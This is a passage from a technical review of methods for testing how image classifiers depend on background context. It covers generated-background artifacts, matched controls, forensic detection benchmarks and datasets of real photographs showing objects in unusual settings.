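Newly drawn objects could produce this. If the generator adds a second dog and the detector finds it, the box counts as false because that dog has no label. A plain red background avoids the problem. Recall, which ignores false boxes, gives some support to this explanation. It fell by 5 points with the caption and by another 5 with the texture. So the texture did make objects harder to find, but this probably didn't show in average precision because fewer false boxes offset the extra misses.

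### A diffusion model as the classifier

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* compared two kinds of classifier on 525 photographs from 20 *ObjectCompose* categories, chosen for image quality, with the four kinds of prompted background. One classifier was OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The other, described earlier, picks the label under which Stable Diffusion 2 reconstructs the picture best. Both use the same text encoder, so a difference between them is unlikely to come from how they represent the category names.

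| Background | OpenCLIP (%) | Diffusion classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.5 | 91.4 |
| Class name | 99.6 | 97.0 |
| Caption | 94.5 | 85.0 |
| Colour | 92.0 | 76.8 |
| Texture | 90.1 | 72.4 |

With the caption as the control, OpenCLIP lost 3.0 points to the editing and another 4.4 to the texture. The diffusion classifier lost more at both stages, 6.5 points and then 12.6, and the gap between the two models was larger at the second stage, when the background no longer suited the object.

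The results show no unfair advantage for the diffusion classifier on the class-name pictures, although it uses Stable Diffusion 2, the model that generated the backgrounds. Naming the class in the prompt removed 29 of the diffusion classifier's 45 errors, a smaller share than the 11 of OpenCLIP's 13.

The study also calculated the ratio of reconstruction error on the object to error on the background. This ratio was about 0.4 to 0.5 for original, class-name and caption backgrounds, and 0.25 to 0.35 for colours and textures. This fits the idea that the background contributes more than the object to the total error, and more so when the background is unusual.

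A classifier built on Stable Diffusion 3 had the same weakness. Its accuracy fell from 42.1% on original photographs to 26.7% on textures, but it started so low that the size of the drop is hard to compare with the others.

### Seals on generated backgrounds

Generators don't always fit a synthetic background to the object. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They generated 15 kinds of background, including a beach, a city and an office, each on a blank canvas. Then they cut the seals out, extended each mask by 3 pixels, blurred its edge slightly and pasted the seals on top.

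These pictures are ordinary composites with synthetic backgrounds. The generator never processed the seal and the scene together, so it could not match the lighting, add a shadow or fit the perspective. A seal photographed from directly above might appear in a street seen from the pavement. The 3-pixel margin also includes a little of the original ice or water.

The researchers pasted the seals from 44 photographs onto each of the 15 backgrounds, which gave 660 composites. The detector found no seal in 42 of them, or 6.4%. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that the detector is strongly independent of context.

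There was no matched-paste control, such as the same seals pasted onto other pictures of floating ice. Such a control matters less when a drop is small, because a small drop means that neither the pasting nor the new scene did much harm, unless they had opposite effects that cancelled out.

The total number of failures may be too low, because a composite counted as a failure only if no detection remained anywhere in the picture. The detector sometimes labelled clouds and studio equipment as seals, and one such false detection would keep a picture from counting as a failure even if the detector missed the real animal. A picture with two seals would also not count if the detector missed only one. Counting the boxes that overlap each pasted seal would solve this.

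Of the 42 failures, 14 occurred on beaches, 8 on rocky ground and 7 in snowy landscapes, with virtually none in offices or cities. Camouflage explains this pattern better than unfamiliar scenery does, since sand, rock and snow can all resemble a seal's coat or blur its outline. If unfamiliarity were the problem, a detector trained on seals among ice should do worse in an office than in snow. False detections could still distort the comparison by hiding more losses in some scenes than in others.

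Aghakishiyeva and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping the scene and using the generator to replace the seals with ice or water. The detector no longer found anything in 36 of the 44 photographs, so it rarely reported a seal from the scene alone. The detections in the other 8 may reflect reliance on context, but an imperfect fill or a seal that the mask missed could also have caused them.

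They then asked the generator for boats in place of the seals. It drew a plausible boat in only 20 of the 44 photographs, and the detector labelled half of those boats as seals. The researchers suggest that the detector confuses the edges and textures of boats with those of seals. The icy scene and the seal-shaped holes that the generator had to fill could also have contributed. Drawing the boats inside rectangular holes would show whether the outline was responsible.

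## Artifacts that image generators add, and controls for them

An image generator can draw a background that fits an object better than a pasted background would, but it may change the object in the process. If it turns a bench into a bed, a classifier that outputs "bed" is right about the picture, but the test will count that output as an error caused by the scene.

### Object expansion

Inpainting models mostly learn by filling small or randomly placed holes in photographs. To replace a background, a model must generate a whole scene around one fixed object, but it often extends the object instead. Eshratifar, Soares and colleagues called this object expansion in *Salient Object-Aware Background Generation using Text-Guided Diffusion Models* (2024). In their examples, table legs grow longer, a bench becomes a bed and a swan merges with a rock. A commercial tool for replacing backgrounds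 also expanded objects.

To measure expansion without human labels, they used the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines whatever object a set of points indicates. They took the points from the original outline, ran SAM on the object before and after the edit, and calculated

E = area(m_o ∪ m_i) − area(m_i)

Here m_i is the region SAM outlines before the edit, m_o is the region it outlines afterwards, ∪ combines the two, and areas are shares of the picture. Suppose an object covers 20% of the picture, and the new region covers 26% but misses a part of the object that covers 2% of the picture. Subtracting the old area from the new one gives 6%, while the formula gives 8%, because it doesn't let the missed part cancel some of the growth.

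The table gives the average expansion as a percentage of the picture. Stable Inpainting 2.0 is a version of Stable Diffusion 2 trained to fill holes.

| Generator | ImageNet | Product photographs | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended Diffusion | 21 | 25 | 21 |
| GLIDE | 18 | 26 | 13 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 15 | 18 | 17 |
| Stable Inpainting 2.0 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Stable Inpainting 2.0 with ControlNet | 4 | 4 | 4 |

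ControlNet is an extra network that reads the object's mask and adjusts the generator's internal values. Eshratifar and colleagues report that it reduced object expansion 3.6-fold, which matches the average of the ratios for five collections. The average expansion fell about threefold, from 10.0% to 3.2% of the picture.

The formula can't give a negative value, so any shadow or patch of floor that SAM includes by mistake counts as expansion. Some of the remaining 4% may be measurement error. Running the same measure on unedited photographs would show how much.

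Expansion remains a problem for newer generators. *simpleposter* (2026) tested FLUX-Fill, an inpainting model, on product pictures and found that it extended the product in 41% of them. Adding a ControlNet reduced this to 23.6%. Training a small set of added weights inside the generator reduced it to 2.8%, and retraining the whole generator to 0.6%. These are shares of pictures, so they aren't comparable with the areas above. The results support the idea that the training holes cause the problem, since training the generator on the new task helped far more than adding a ControlNet. It is less clear whether the same training would protect animals.

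### Why expansion can spoil a control

Malik and colleagues used the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 2 for *ObjectCompose*. They noticed that small objects sometimes spread into the background, especially when the prompt was only the class name. To limit this, they chose photographs with large objects and slightly enlarged the masks.

Another test by Malik and colleagues suggests that some expansion remained. They ran the segmentation model that had made the original masks on the edited pictures, then measured the overlap between the old and new masks as the area they shared divided by the total area they covered. The overlap was at least 0.8 in 65% of pictures with class-name backgrounds and 70% with caption backgrounds, but in 90% with colour backgrounds and 91% with texture backgrounds. They present the low overlaps as failures of the segmentation model, and many may be, but the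 same pattern would appear if the generator had extended the object or drawn another one beside it.

If so, the caption edit damages more pictures than the colour and texture edits it serves as a control for. The subtraction would then overstate how much of the drop comes from editing and understate how much comes from the new background.

The problem seems smaller when both backgrounds are realistic scenes. Eshratifar and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a likely and an unlikely place for each object and used the answers as prompts for Stable Inpainting 2.0, which expanded objects by 10.4% of the picture in likely places and 10.2% in unlikely ones. A same-context edit is therefore probably a fairer control for an unusual scene than for a plain-colour background.

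Expansion also varies by type of object. It was worst for food, kitchenware and furniture, and mildest for animals and sports equipment. If a test finds that generated backgrounds affect the classification of chairs more than that of dogs, this difference in expansion could be the cause.

### Damage to the object itself

LANCE, which edits a whole picture to match a reworded caption, can change the object itself. Malik and colleagues tested this by masking the background in both the original and the edited pictures. Seven classifiers averaged 84.4% accuracy on the original objects and 71.6% on the edited ones. This 12.8-point drop, with no scene visible, is about as large as the 12.3-point drop they found for whole pictures.

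Object damage doesn't necessarily explain the entire drop for whole pictures. Accuracy on masked originals was already much lower, and the drop, measured in log-odds, was 0.76 with backgrounds masked and 1.99 with them visible. An edit that moved an object partly outside its mask would also make the damage look worse than it was. Still, LANCE clearly changes objects enough to make its results poor evidence of reliance on context.

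A mask doesn't fully protect the object either. Generators that work on a latent, the compressed grid described earlier, protect the object in that grid but not in the finished pixels. Stable Diffusion 2 turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each. That leaves 16,384 numbers to represent 786,432 colour values, a 48-fold reduction. The part of the program that compresses and redraws the picture is called an autoencoder.

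The image generator's decoder has to reconstruct fine detail from a compressed version of the picture, so it slightly changes the whole picture, including the object. Each cell of the compressed version covers a block of 8 by 8 pixels. The mask uses the same grid, so it can't accurately outline parts of the object that are thinner than a cell, as a whisker or a spider's leg can be. *ObjectCompose*'s published algorithm ends with the decoder and doesn't restore the object's original pixels.

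### Traces of the autoencoder

*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) measured how conspicuous the autoencoder's trace is to detectors of edited images by switching the generated content, the trace and the seam on and off separately. Passing a real photograph through the autoencoder, with no other change, gave a fake rate of 0.91. Replacing every synthesised pixel with real content changed the rate by only about one point.

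The study also restored the original pixels outside the filled region of inpainted pictures. The generated content was still there, but the performance of 14 detectors and two commercial services fell toward chance. Most had evidently relied on the trace that covers the whole picture.

Generated regions still differ from real ones in other ways when both carry the autoencoder's trace. *Less Supervision, Better Generalization* (2026) tested a model that marks which part of a picture a generator has edited. The researchers passed each edited picture through an autoencoder again, which left a fresh trace on the edited and unedited parts alike. The model's F1, a score lowered by both missed pixels and false alarms, fell by only 2.6 to 4.6 points, for example from 49.3% to 44.8%. The scores were low even before this extra pass, but the model kept most of its ability to find the edits.

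### What the generator expects to see

A generator also learns which things usually occur together, so Xiao and colleagues chose not to use learned inpainting for ImageNet-9. They worried that a model might learn to fill a hole in a flower with an insect. If they had just removed an insect from the picture, the "background" would then contain the class that the test was supposed to exclude.

The same tendency can lead a generator to add scenery that suits the object, even when the background is meant to be unrelated to it. If a generator is asked to put a duck in a desert and draws a pond beside it, the pond will help a classifier recognise the duck, and the test will underestimate how much the classifier relies on context.

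The background-only tests in *ObjectCompose* give some idea of the size of this effect. DINOv2 identified the masked object for 39.0% of original backgrounds, 40.6% of caption backgrounds and 54.7% of class-name backgrounds. CLIP's score rose similarly on class-name backgrounds. The text encoder that CLIP shares with the generator might explain that rise, but it can't explain DINOv2's, because DINOv2 doesn't use that encoder. The pictures themselves must therefore contain class cues. Only the original object was masked, so these cues could be typical scenery or newly drawn animals.

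A generator may also fail to follow an unusual prompt, as when Aghakishiyeva and colleagues tried to replace seals with boats. Eshratifar and colleagues found no such problem with their unlikely prompts. CLIP's score for the match between picture and prompt was higher for unlikely places (29.0) than for likely ones (25.9). Scores for different prompts are hard to compare, though, since "in the sky" may be easier to match than "in a room".

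With the ControlNet that limits expansion, the score fell by 1.2 for unlikely places and by 0.2 for likely ones. Keeping the object intact may therefore make an unusual scene slightly harder to generate.

Even when the generator draws the requested scene, the object may not fit into it. *InpaintDPO* (2025) trains a generator on pairs of better and worse pictures to avoid implausible spatial relationships between a kept object and its new background. The need for such training suggests that a generated scene can still leave an object at the wrong scale or without support. If these errors are more common in unusual scenes, the same-context control won't remove their effect.

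### Filtering the edits

Researchers often make more edits than they need and discard the bad ones. If they use a recognition model to choose which to keep, they can also discard the images that cause the errors the test is meant to find.

Suppose an experimenter uses a generator to put 100 cows on beaches (the numbers are invented). The generator spoils 20 of the cows and leaves 80 intact. CLIP recognises none of the spoiled cows, and it also misses 20 of the intact ones because of the beach. Keeping only the cows that CLIP recognises leaves 60 pictures. A second classifier misclassifies 15 of the 20 intact cows that CLIP rejected and 6 of the 60 that remain. Its error rate on all the intact cows is 21 in 80, or 26%, but its error rate on the filtered pictures is only 6 in 60, or 10%.

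The bias from filtering edits with CLIP depends on how similar CLIP's errors are to those of the classifier being tested. Filtering would help a classifier related to CLIP more than an unrelated one, so it could also change which classifier looks better. Keeping only edits that fool some model creates the opposite bias, as in the search for the worst ImageNet-9 backgrounds.

A filter can also favour small changes. Malik and colleagues point out that LANCE requires making several versions of a picture and selecting the one most faithful to the original. That version may also be the one whose scene changed least.

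### BG-REAL and its matched controls

The forensic results above suggest comparing an edited picture with a real one that has gone through the same processing. Uluirmak and Kurban (2026) built the BG-REAL benchmark on this principle in *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement*. It contains 25,624 images made from 2,485 photographs, each with one dominant subject.

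Each edit pastes the subject onto another photograph, generates a new background, or adds or removes one background object. In some composites, a network also adjusts the subject's colours to match the scene, a step called harmonisation. One method changes the lighting on the subject as it generates the background.

The controls keep the original scene:

- For pasting, the control puts the subject onto a resampled copy of its own photograph.
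- For harmonisation, the control is the original photograph after the harmonising network has processed it.
- For generated, relit and local edits, the photograph passes through an autoencoder, and the subject's original pixels then go back on top.

Uluirmak and Kurban used AUROC to measure how well detectors separated edits from these controls. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen edit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows results for two detectors as released, TruFor, which detects manipulated regions, and B-Free, which detects AI-generated images. It also shows results for Mesorch after further training on BG-REAL.

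| Edit | TruFor | B-Free | Mesorch, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted onto another photograph | 0.914 | 0.804 | 0.986 |
| Pasted and harmonised | 0.886 | 0.779 | 0.983 |
| Background by Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.587 | 0.794 | 0.973 |
| Subject relit, background generated | 0.483 | 0.871 | 0.986 |
| One background object added or removed | 0.598 | 0.113 | 0.777 |
| Background by SDXL | 0.580 | 0.880 | 0.869 |
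| Background by Kandinsky 2.2 | 0.729 | 0.772 | 0.993 |
| Background by FLUX.1 Fill | 0.623 | 0.876 | 0.840 |

B-Free's results change most when the edits and controls have matched processing. Its AUROC for separating the SDXL, Kandinsky and FLUX edits from untouched photographs was 0.92 to 1.00, but for separating them from their autoencoder controls, it was 0.77 to 0.88. At its chosen threshold, B-Free flagged 94% of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoder controls as manipulated, compared with 35% of untouched photographs.

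Its score of 0.113 on local edits means it usually gave the control the higher score. The autoencoder had redrawn the control's whole background, while the edit had changed only a small region.

TruFor did well on pasted subjects and poorly on most generated backgrounds, probably because it had learned to find the edges that pasting leaves. After training on BG-REAL, Mesorch separated most full-background edits from their controls. It did less well on local edits and on backgrounds from SDXL and FLUX, two generators that weren't in its training set. It separated Kandinsky's edits almost perfectly, though Kandinsky wasn't in the training set either, so edits from an unfamiliar generator aren't always harder to detect.

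Uluirmak and Kurban conclude that the best retrained detectors respond to the replaced background and not just to the processing. But the autoencoder control contains no newly generated scenery, so a detector could distinguish an edited picture from the control by the traces of denoising, even if the new scene were the same as the old one. A same-context edit, which generates a new background of the same kind, would separate the effect of the scene from the effect of these traces. The relit pictures also differ from their control in lighting, because the control keeps the subject's original lighting.

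File storage can also produce a false result. In an earlier release of BG-REAL, untouched photographs were lossless files, while the controls and most edits were JPEGs. A simple classifier given only file properties such as format and size flagged 30% of the untouched photographs and all of the controls. In the current release, every version of a photograph has the same format and JPEG quality, and such a classifier flags 89% of the untouched photographs and 90% of the controls.

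BG-REAL also filters its images without a recognition model. It rejects a picture if the typical error between the kept subject and the original exceeds about 4.5 on the 255-level brightness scale, or if the edit changes less than 30% of the intended region. In total, quality control removed 0.4% of the pictures. But Uluirmak and Kurban ran no human study, and they acknowledge that some composites have visibly wrong light or perspective.

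### What a detectable trace implies for recognition

BG-REAL doesn't measure whether the autoencoder makes objects harder to recognise. A classifier learns to name objects, so it may ignore the traces of processing that forensic detectors learn to find. On *ObjectCompose*'s COCO photographs, caption backgrounds barely lowered ResNet-50's accuracy, even though the decoder had redrawn the pictures. This suggests that the trace does little harm to this classifier, unless the new backgrounds happened to help enough to cancel the harm.

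An edit that a detector misses can still change a classifier's answer, for example by extending a chair leg. A trace of the edit can also make an object easier to recognise, for example if its original pixels stand out from a smoother generated background.

The direct test is to run an object classifier on the autoencoder controls and on the original photographs. Uluirmak and Kurban have released their images, so other researchers could do this without generating new ones.

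### A procedure for generated edits

The experimenter should save every version of a picture in the same format and quality before comparing them. The controls below then detect different faults.

| Control | What it can catch | Published tests that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the unedited photograph through the autoencoder | Lost detail and the decoder's trace | *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*; Uluirmak and Kurban, with the subject restored |
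| Make a same-context edit | Expansion, extra objects and other faults of redrawing | Li and colleagues; Malik and colleagues |
| Restore the object's original pixels and test for a new seam | Changes inside the outline, and any harm from restoring it | Uluirmak and Kurban restore the subject; *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* tests the seam separately |
| Repeat with a second generator | Faults and associations peculiar to one generator | Uluirmak and Kurban |
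| Have people check the label and outline | Expansion, a changed object or a second object | Bersch and colleagues, for inpainted backgrounds |

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90 of 100 photographs (again with invented numbers). It labels 89 correctly after the photographs pass through the autoencoder, 85 after a same-context edit and 70 after an edit with an unusual scene. The autoencoder then accounts for 1 of the 20 lost correct labels, redrawing for another 4 and the change of scene for 15. As with ordinary composites, the figure of 15 applies to unedited photographs only if the faults reduce accuracy equally in both scenes.

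To test whether restoring the original object creates a seam, the experimenter pastes it back into the autoencoded photograph, whose scene hasn't changed. If accuracy falls, say from 89% to 86%, the boundary between original and redrawn pixels is probably the cause, and the experimenter should blend it better or leave the object as the decoder drew it. Restoring the object won't remove an extra leg that the generator drew outside the mask.

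The effect of a same-context edit needs to be measured too. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) does this for a related control, an edit with the instruction to change nothing in the picture. Qwen3.5-9B, a vision-language model, judged 500 pairs of a picture and a sentence, and the test measured how far its answer probabilities moved after an edit, on a scale from 0 to 1. The "change nothing" edit moved them by 0.035 on average, and removing an object moved them by about 0.096. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the figures were 0.079 and about 0.138.

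The study concludes that editing artifacts alone don't explain the effect of removing objects. That seems right, but the control produced 36% of the shift in one case and 57% in the other. Some of the 57% could be ordinary variation between the model's step-by-step answers. Running the model repeatedly on the unedited picture would measure that variation.

Using a second generator helps only with faults that the two generators don't share. In Eshratifar and colleagues' comparison, all four generators without a ControlNet expanded objects, so agreement between two of them wouldn't rule out expansion. The second generator should also receive the same masks and prompts as the first.

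Automatic measures can reduce human checking. *PosterMaker* (2025) trained a detector of extended objects on 20,000 hand-annotated pictures. A similar detector could pick out doubtful edits for people to examine, but it would first need testing on the categories in question.

Human checkers should name the object without knowing the intended label, and outline it without seeing the original mask. They should check images the classifier got right as well as those it got wrong, because a second dog in the picture may have helped it give the right answer. Malik and colleagues examined the pictures that the largest EVA-CLIP model still misclassified on coloured backgrounds, and found that complex patterns caused the confusion more often than extra objects did. When the checkers reject one version of a photograph, the experimenter should drop that photograph from every condition, so that the congruent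 and incongruent edits still show the same objects.

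## Unedited photographs of objects in unusual places

The earlier examples of cows on beaches were invented, but real photographs of such scenes exist. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona ran three photographs of cows through a commercial labelling service. The service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For the other two photographs, which showed cows on beaches, its top five labels included "beach" and "water" but not "cow".

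Nobody pasted these cows, so such photographs fill the missing cell of the two-by-two design, but with different cows. The gap between two sets of real photographs is therefore

accuracy in usual places − accuracy in unusual places = effect of the scene + effect of everything else that differs

The last term includes the object's pose, distance and lighting, the camera, and the photographer's reasons for taking the picture.

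### Animals at new camera locations

Camera traps are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement, so no photographer frames the picture and the background hardly changes between pictures. Beery and colleagues collected 57,868 camera-trap pictures from 20 places in the American Southwest, covering 15 kinds of animal. They trained a network on pictures taken on even-numbered days at ten of the places, then tested it on pictures from odd-numbered days at the same places and on pictures from nine new places. One version of the network received whole pictures, and another received only the box around the animal.

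| Input | Error at familiar places | Error at new places | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 points |
| Animal's box | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 points |

Cropping to the box removes most of the scene but barely changes the loss in log-odds, which is 1.08 for whole pictures and 1.01 for boxes. The loss in percentage points halves, but this doesn't show that half of it comes from scenery outside the box, because cropping also enlarges the animal, which makes the task easier everywhere. The corners of the box still contain some scenery, but much of the remaining loss could come from other things that change with the place. For example, some cameras use infrared light and others a white flash, and an animal may pass closer to one camera than another.

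The new locations are also unfamiliar rather than incongruent, because a bobcat there is still in its normal habitat. Each location has its own mix of animals, so a network can learn to associate a particular bush with opossums, and this shortcut stops working elsewhere. Relying on that bush is a different kind of context reliance from expecting cows on grass. The familiar locations may have another advantage, because the same individual animal could appear on both even and odd days.

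Finding animals was less of a problem than naming them. A detector's average precision fell from 77.1% at familiar places to 70.2% at new ones. When Beery and colleagues used only the most confident box from each burst of pictures, it fell only from 84.8% to 84.1%. Dark, blurred or partly hidden animals evidently caused more trouble at new places than at familiar ones. This resembles the interaction between artifacts and scene described earlier, except that the faults here are natural and not caused by editing.

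A larger change of place alters more than the background. *WildIng* (2026) uses this collection together with camera-trap pictures from the Serengeti. The two sets also differ in habitat and species, and possibly in cameras.

### Household objects in assigned rooms

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph objects at home. A phone app randomly assigned each picture one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. The collection has 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories.

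On the 113 object classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, six networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet's photographs than on ImageNet's. Seven people recognised about 95% of the objects, so most of the photographs showed enough to identify them.

Very little of the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to *ObjectNet* can be attributed to the room. ImageNet mostly shows chairs upright and from the side, while *ObjectNet* may show one upside down in a bathroom, photographed from above. If a network misclassifies that chair, the error may have nothing to do with the bathroom. The two datasets also show different chairs, and those in *ObjectNet* were photographed with phones by people who weren't trying to take an attractive picture.

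Comparing rooms within *ObjectNet* should work better, because random assignment balances angle and rotation between the rooms on average. Barbu and colleagues did this for one network, ResNet-152. For each category, they ranked the four rooms from best to worst, then averaged the scores at each rank across categories. The best and worst rooms differed by 15 points, as did the best and worst camera angles, while the best and worst rotations differed by 20.

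Ranking the rooms by accuracy produces a gap between the best and the worst even when the room makes no difference. Each category has about 160 pictures, or 40 per room. Suppose the network had the same 29% chance, its overall accuracy, of recognising an object in every room. The best of the four scores would still beat the worst by about 15 points on average, or perhaps 12 because categories vary in difficulty. Most of the published gap could therefore be chance. Ranking the rooms on half of the pictures and measuring the gap on the other half would show how much of it is not.

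The room where a network recognizes an object best also isn't necessarily the room where the object belongs. Comparing teapots in kitchens with teapots in bathrooms would be more useful, and the published labels for each picture make this possible. Even then, the comparison wouldn't fully separate the effect of the room from that of viewpoint. People could match the requested rotation only to within about 20 degrees, and they chose where in the room to put the object and how much clutter to leave around it. Barbu and colleagues also discarded about 48% of the submitted pictures, which could upset the balance between rooms.

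### Photographs found with a search engine

Kattakinda and Feizi (2021), in *FOCUS*, searched the web for phrases such as "car in rain" and "plane on water". Paid workers then labelled the time of day, weather and location in each picture. This gave about 21,000 photographs of ten kinds of object. The researchers called a location uncommon for an object if few pictures showed it there, and they counted night, rain, snow and fog as uncommon for every kind of object.

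Across the eight models tested, accuracy was 15 to 20 points lower in uncommon locations than in common ones, 17 to 23 points lower in uncommon weather, and 0 to 12 points lower at night. CLIP had the smallest location gap and ResNet-50 the largest.

The weather result is weak evidence about context, since fog and falling snow hide the object. Half of the pictures with uncommon weather also have an uncommon location, compared with a quarter of the rest, so location could explain about 5 points of the weather gap. Weather should explain only about one point of the location gap, since about 9% of pictures in uncommon locations have uncommon weather, compared with 3% in common locations.

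A more serious problem is that the objects themselves can differ along with the setting. A search for planes on water finds seaplanes, but ImageNet's two airplane categories are airliners and warplanes. In one published example, ResNet-50 labelled a cat in water "brown bear", apparently because the water had changed the cat's appearance by wetting its brown fur.

Some answers counted as errors may be reasonable. The models could assign any of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and some of those describe surroundings. ResNet-50 labelled one picture "seashore", which counted as wrong because the intended answer was an object. When an object is in an unusual location, the picture may contain more things that a model could reasonably label.

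Kattakinda and Feizi tried to confirm their choice of uncommon locations with a statistical test that flags pictures unlike ImageNet's. It flagged 26% to 33% of the dog pictures, depending on the location, and 86% to 93% of the plane pictures. The kind of object evidently affected the results much more than the location did, so the test only weakly supports their choice.

### The same kinds of animal on two backgrounds

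In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a collection of photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife. They removed pictures in which the animal was small, hidden or ambiguous, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. Then they ran a CLIP model on each kind of animal. If its accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds, they kept the photographs with the highest-accuracy background as "easy" and those with the lowest-accuracy background as "hard". This left 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

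The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures in the sky and 41.8% in trees. The gap in accuracy between the two backgrounds, averaged over all the animals, was 30.2 points for CLIP and 15.4 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues concluded that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these backgrounds.

However, Wang and colleagues had used the CLIP model's own errors to decide which backgrounds counted as easy and hard. They also built a second version using ResNet-50's errors. The table gives the gap on both versions in percentage points, with the source of each CLIP model's training pictures in brackets.

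| Model | Backgrounds chosen by CLIP's errors | Backgrounds chosen by ResNet-50's errors |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (LAION-400M), used for choosing | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (LAION-2B) | 24.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| ResNet-50, used for choosing | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 13.6 | 22.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 7.7 | 12.7 |

The order of CLIP and ResNet-50 reverses. The CLIP model used for the selection has a gap 10.5 points larger on the version selected with it than on the other version. The gaps of two related models grow by only about 4 points, so roughly 6 points of the increase seem specific to that model. The same comparison between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 gives about 3 points. These figures are rough because the two versions don't always use the same backgrounds for an animal.

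Some of the exaggeration arises because the test gave CLIP only one sentence per animal to match. When Wang and colleagues averaged over 80 sentences, the gap fell from 30.2 to 23.5 points for the model used to choose the photographs and from 23.5 to 20.1 points for the OpenAI model.

Every model in the table has a gap on both versions, so the remaining gap isn't just an accident of selection. Wang and colleagues also counted backgrounds in web pictures from the same family of sources as LAION-400M, and the easy background was the more common one for 36 of 44 animals. This fits the idea that the models learned which backgrounds usually appear with each animal.

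Photographs of an animal against different backgrounds often differ in its pose or colour too. Vultures spread their wings in the sky and fold them in trees, and flamingos stand in water but fly in the sky. Arctic foxes and ptarmigans are white in winter and brown in summer, so CounterAnimal's change from snow to grass often changes the animal's colour as well as its background.

Two later studies support this doubt. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) used a mask to remove the background before classifying the object. For some CLIP models, the gap between the easy and hard photographs hardly changed, staying at around 10 points for one and 6 for another. If the background had caused these gaps, removing it should have shrunk them. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors mainly to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar species. Both studies rely on masking,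 which can itself distort a model's answers, but such a distortion would be unlikely to leave the gap almost exactly the same size.

Differences in an animal's coat also complicate a newer use of unedited photographs. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) trains models to tell apart pairs such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, with each bird on only one background, and tests them mostly with the backgrounds swapped. This follows the Waterbirds design but avoids its compositing artifacts. However, when a model misclassifies a ptarmigan in grass, the error may come from the bird's brown plumage rather than the grass.

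Better models lose less on CounterAnimal. The most accurate CLIP model scored 90.2% on the easy photographs and 83.7% on the hard ones, a gap of 6.6 points. The gap is smaller partly because the model's accuracy is closer to 100%, but it is also smaller in log-odds, at 0.59 compared with 0.98 for the OpenAI model in the table. Wang and colleagues also tested MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, two models that answer questions about pictures, giving them 20 possible answers per animal. Their gaps were 8.3 and 10.0 points, but they recognised fewer than half of even the easy animals, so a small gap is weak evidence of robustness. Both models are old, and their results are a poor guide to current ones.

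*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorted the photographs in each category by how strongly they showed cues that usually accompany the object, then compared the accuracy of 89 models at the top and bottom of the ranking. The accuracy gaps for individual categories correlated at 0.69 on average between pairs of models. This agreement doesn't show what causes the gaps, because the models may have learned the same cues, or the photographs at the bottom may just show objects that are harder to recognise.

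### Comparison with edited images

Edited and unedited pictures mostly agree on the direction of the effect. Accuracy is lower in unusual places, as it also was in ContextShift's check on unedited COCO photographs. ResNet-50 appears in several of the tests, which gives a rough comparison of size:

| Comparison | Pictures | Gap for ResNet-50 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9, same-class and random-class backgrounds | composites | 6 |
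| FOCUS, common and uncommon locations | unedited | 20 |
| CounterAnimal, backgrounds chosen by CLIP's errors | unedited | 15 |
| CounterAnimal, backgrounds chosen by ResNet-50's errors | unedited | 28 |

For CLIP, the background effects measured with composites and with unedited photographs are closer in size. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on the Waterbirds composites, where changing to the wrong background lowered accuracy by 18.2 points for waterbirds and 8.6 for landbirds. On the unedited photographs in CounterAnimal, the gaps for OpenAI's CLIP models ranged from 13 to 24 points.

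The first table does not show that composites understate ResNet-50's context reliance by a factor of three, because the tests differ in other ways. Random-class backgrounds in ImageNet-9 sometimes suit the object, while CounterAnimal deliberately keeps the worst background for each animal. CounterAnimal also requires the right answer among 1,000 categories, so confusing two similar birds counts as an error, whereas ImageNet-9 and FOCUS accept any bird. The gaps in unedited photographs also include the effects of differences in pose, distance and coat, which a composite holds fixed.

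Those differences probably make the real-photograph gaps too large in most cases, but selection could make them too small. A person who photographs a cat in a stream usually makes sure the cat is visible, and a search engine is more likely to return the picture if the cat is obvious. Wang and colleagues removed animals that were small or hidden. Cats in streams may be much harder to recognise when nobody has composed the picture.

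### Photographing the same object in several places

Most of these problems would disappear if experimenters carried the same object from place to place. They could photograph a kettle in two kitchens, in a bathroom and on a beach, keeping the camera at the same height, distance and angle, with the same side of the kettle facing the lens. The light on the beach would still differ from the light indoors, so they would need to repeat the pictures under several kinds of light or bring a lamp.

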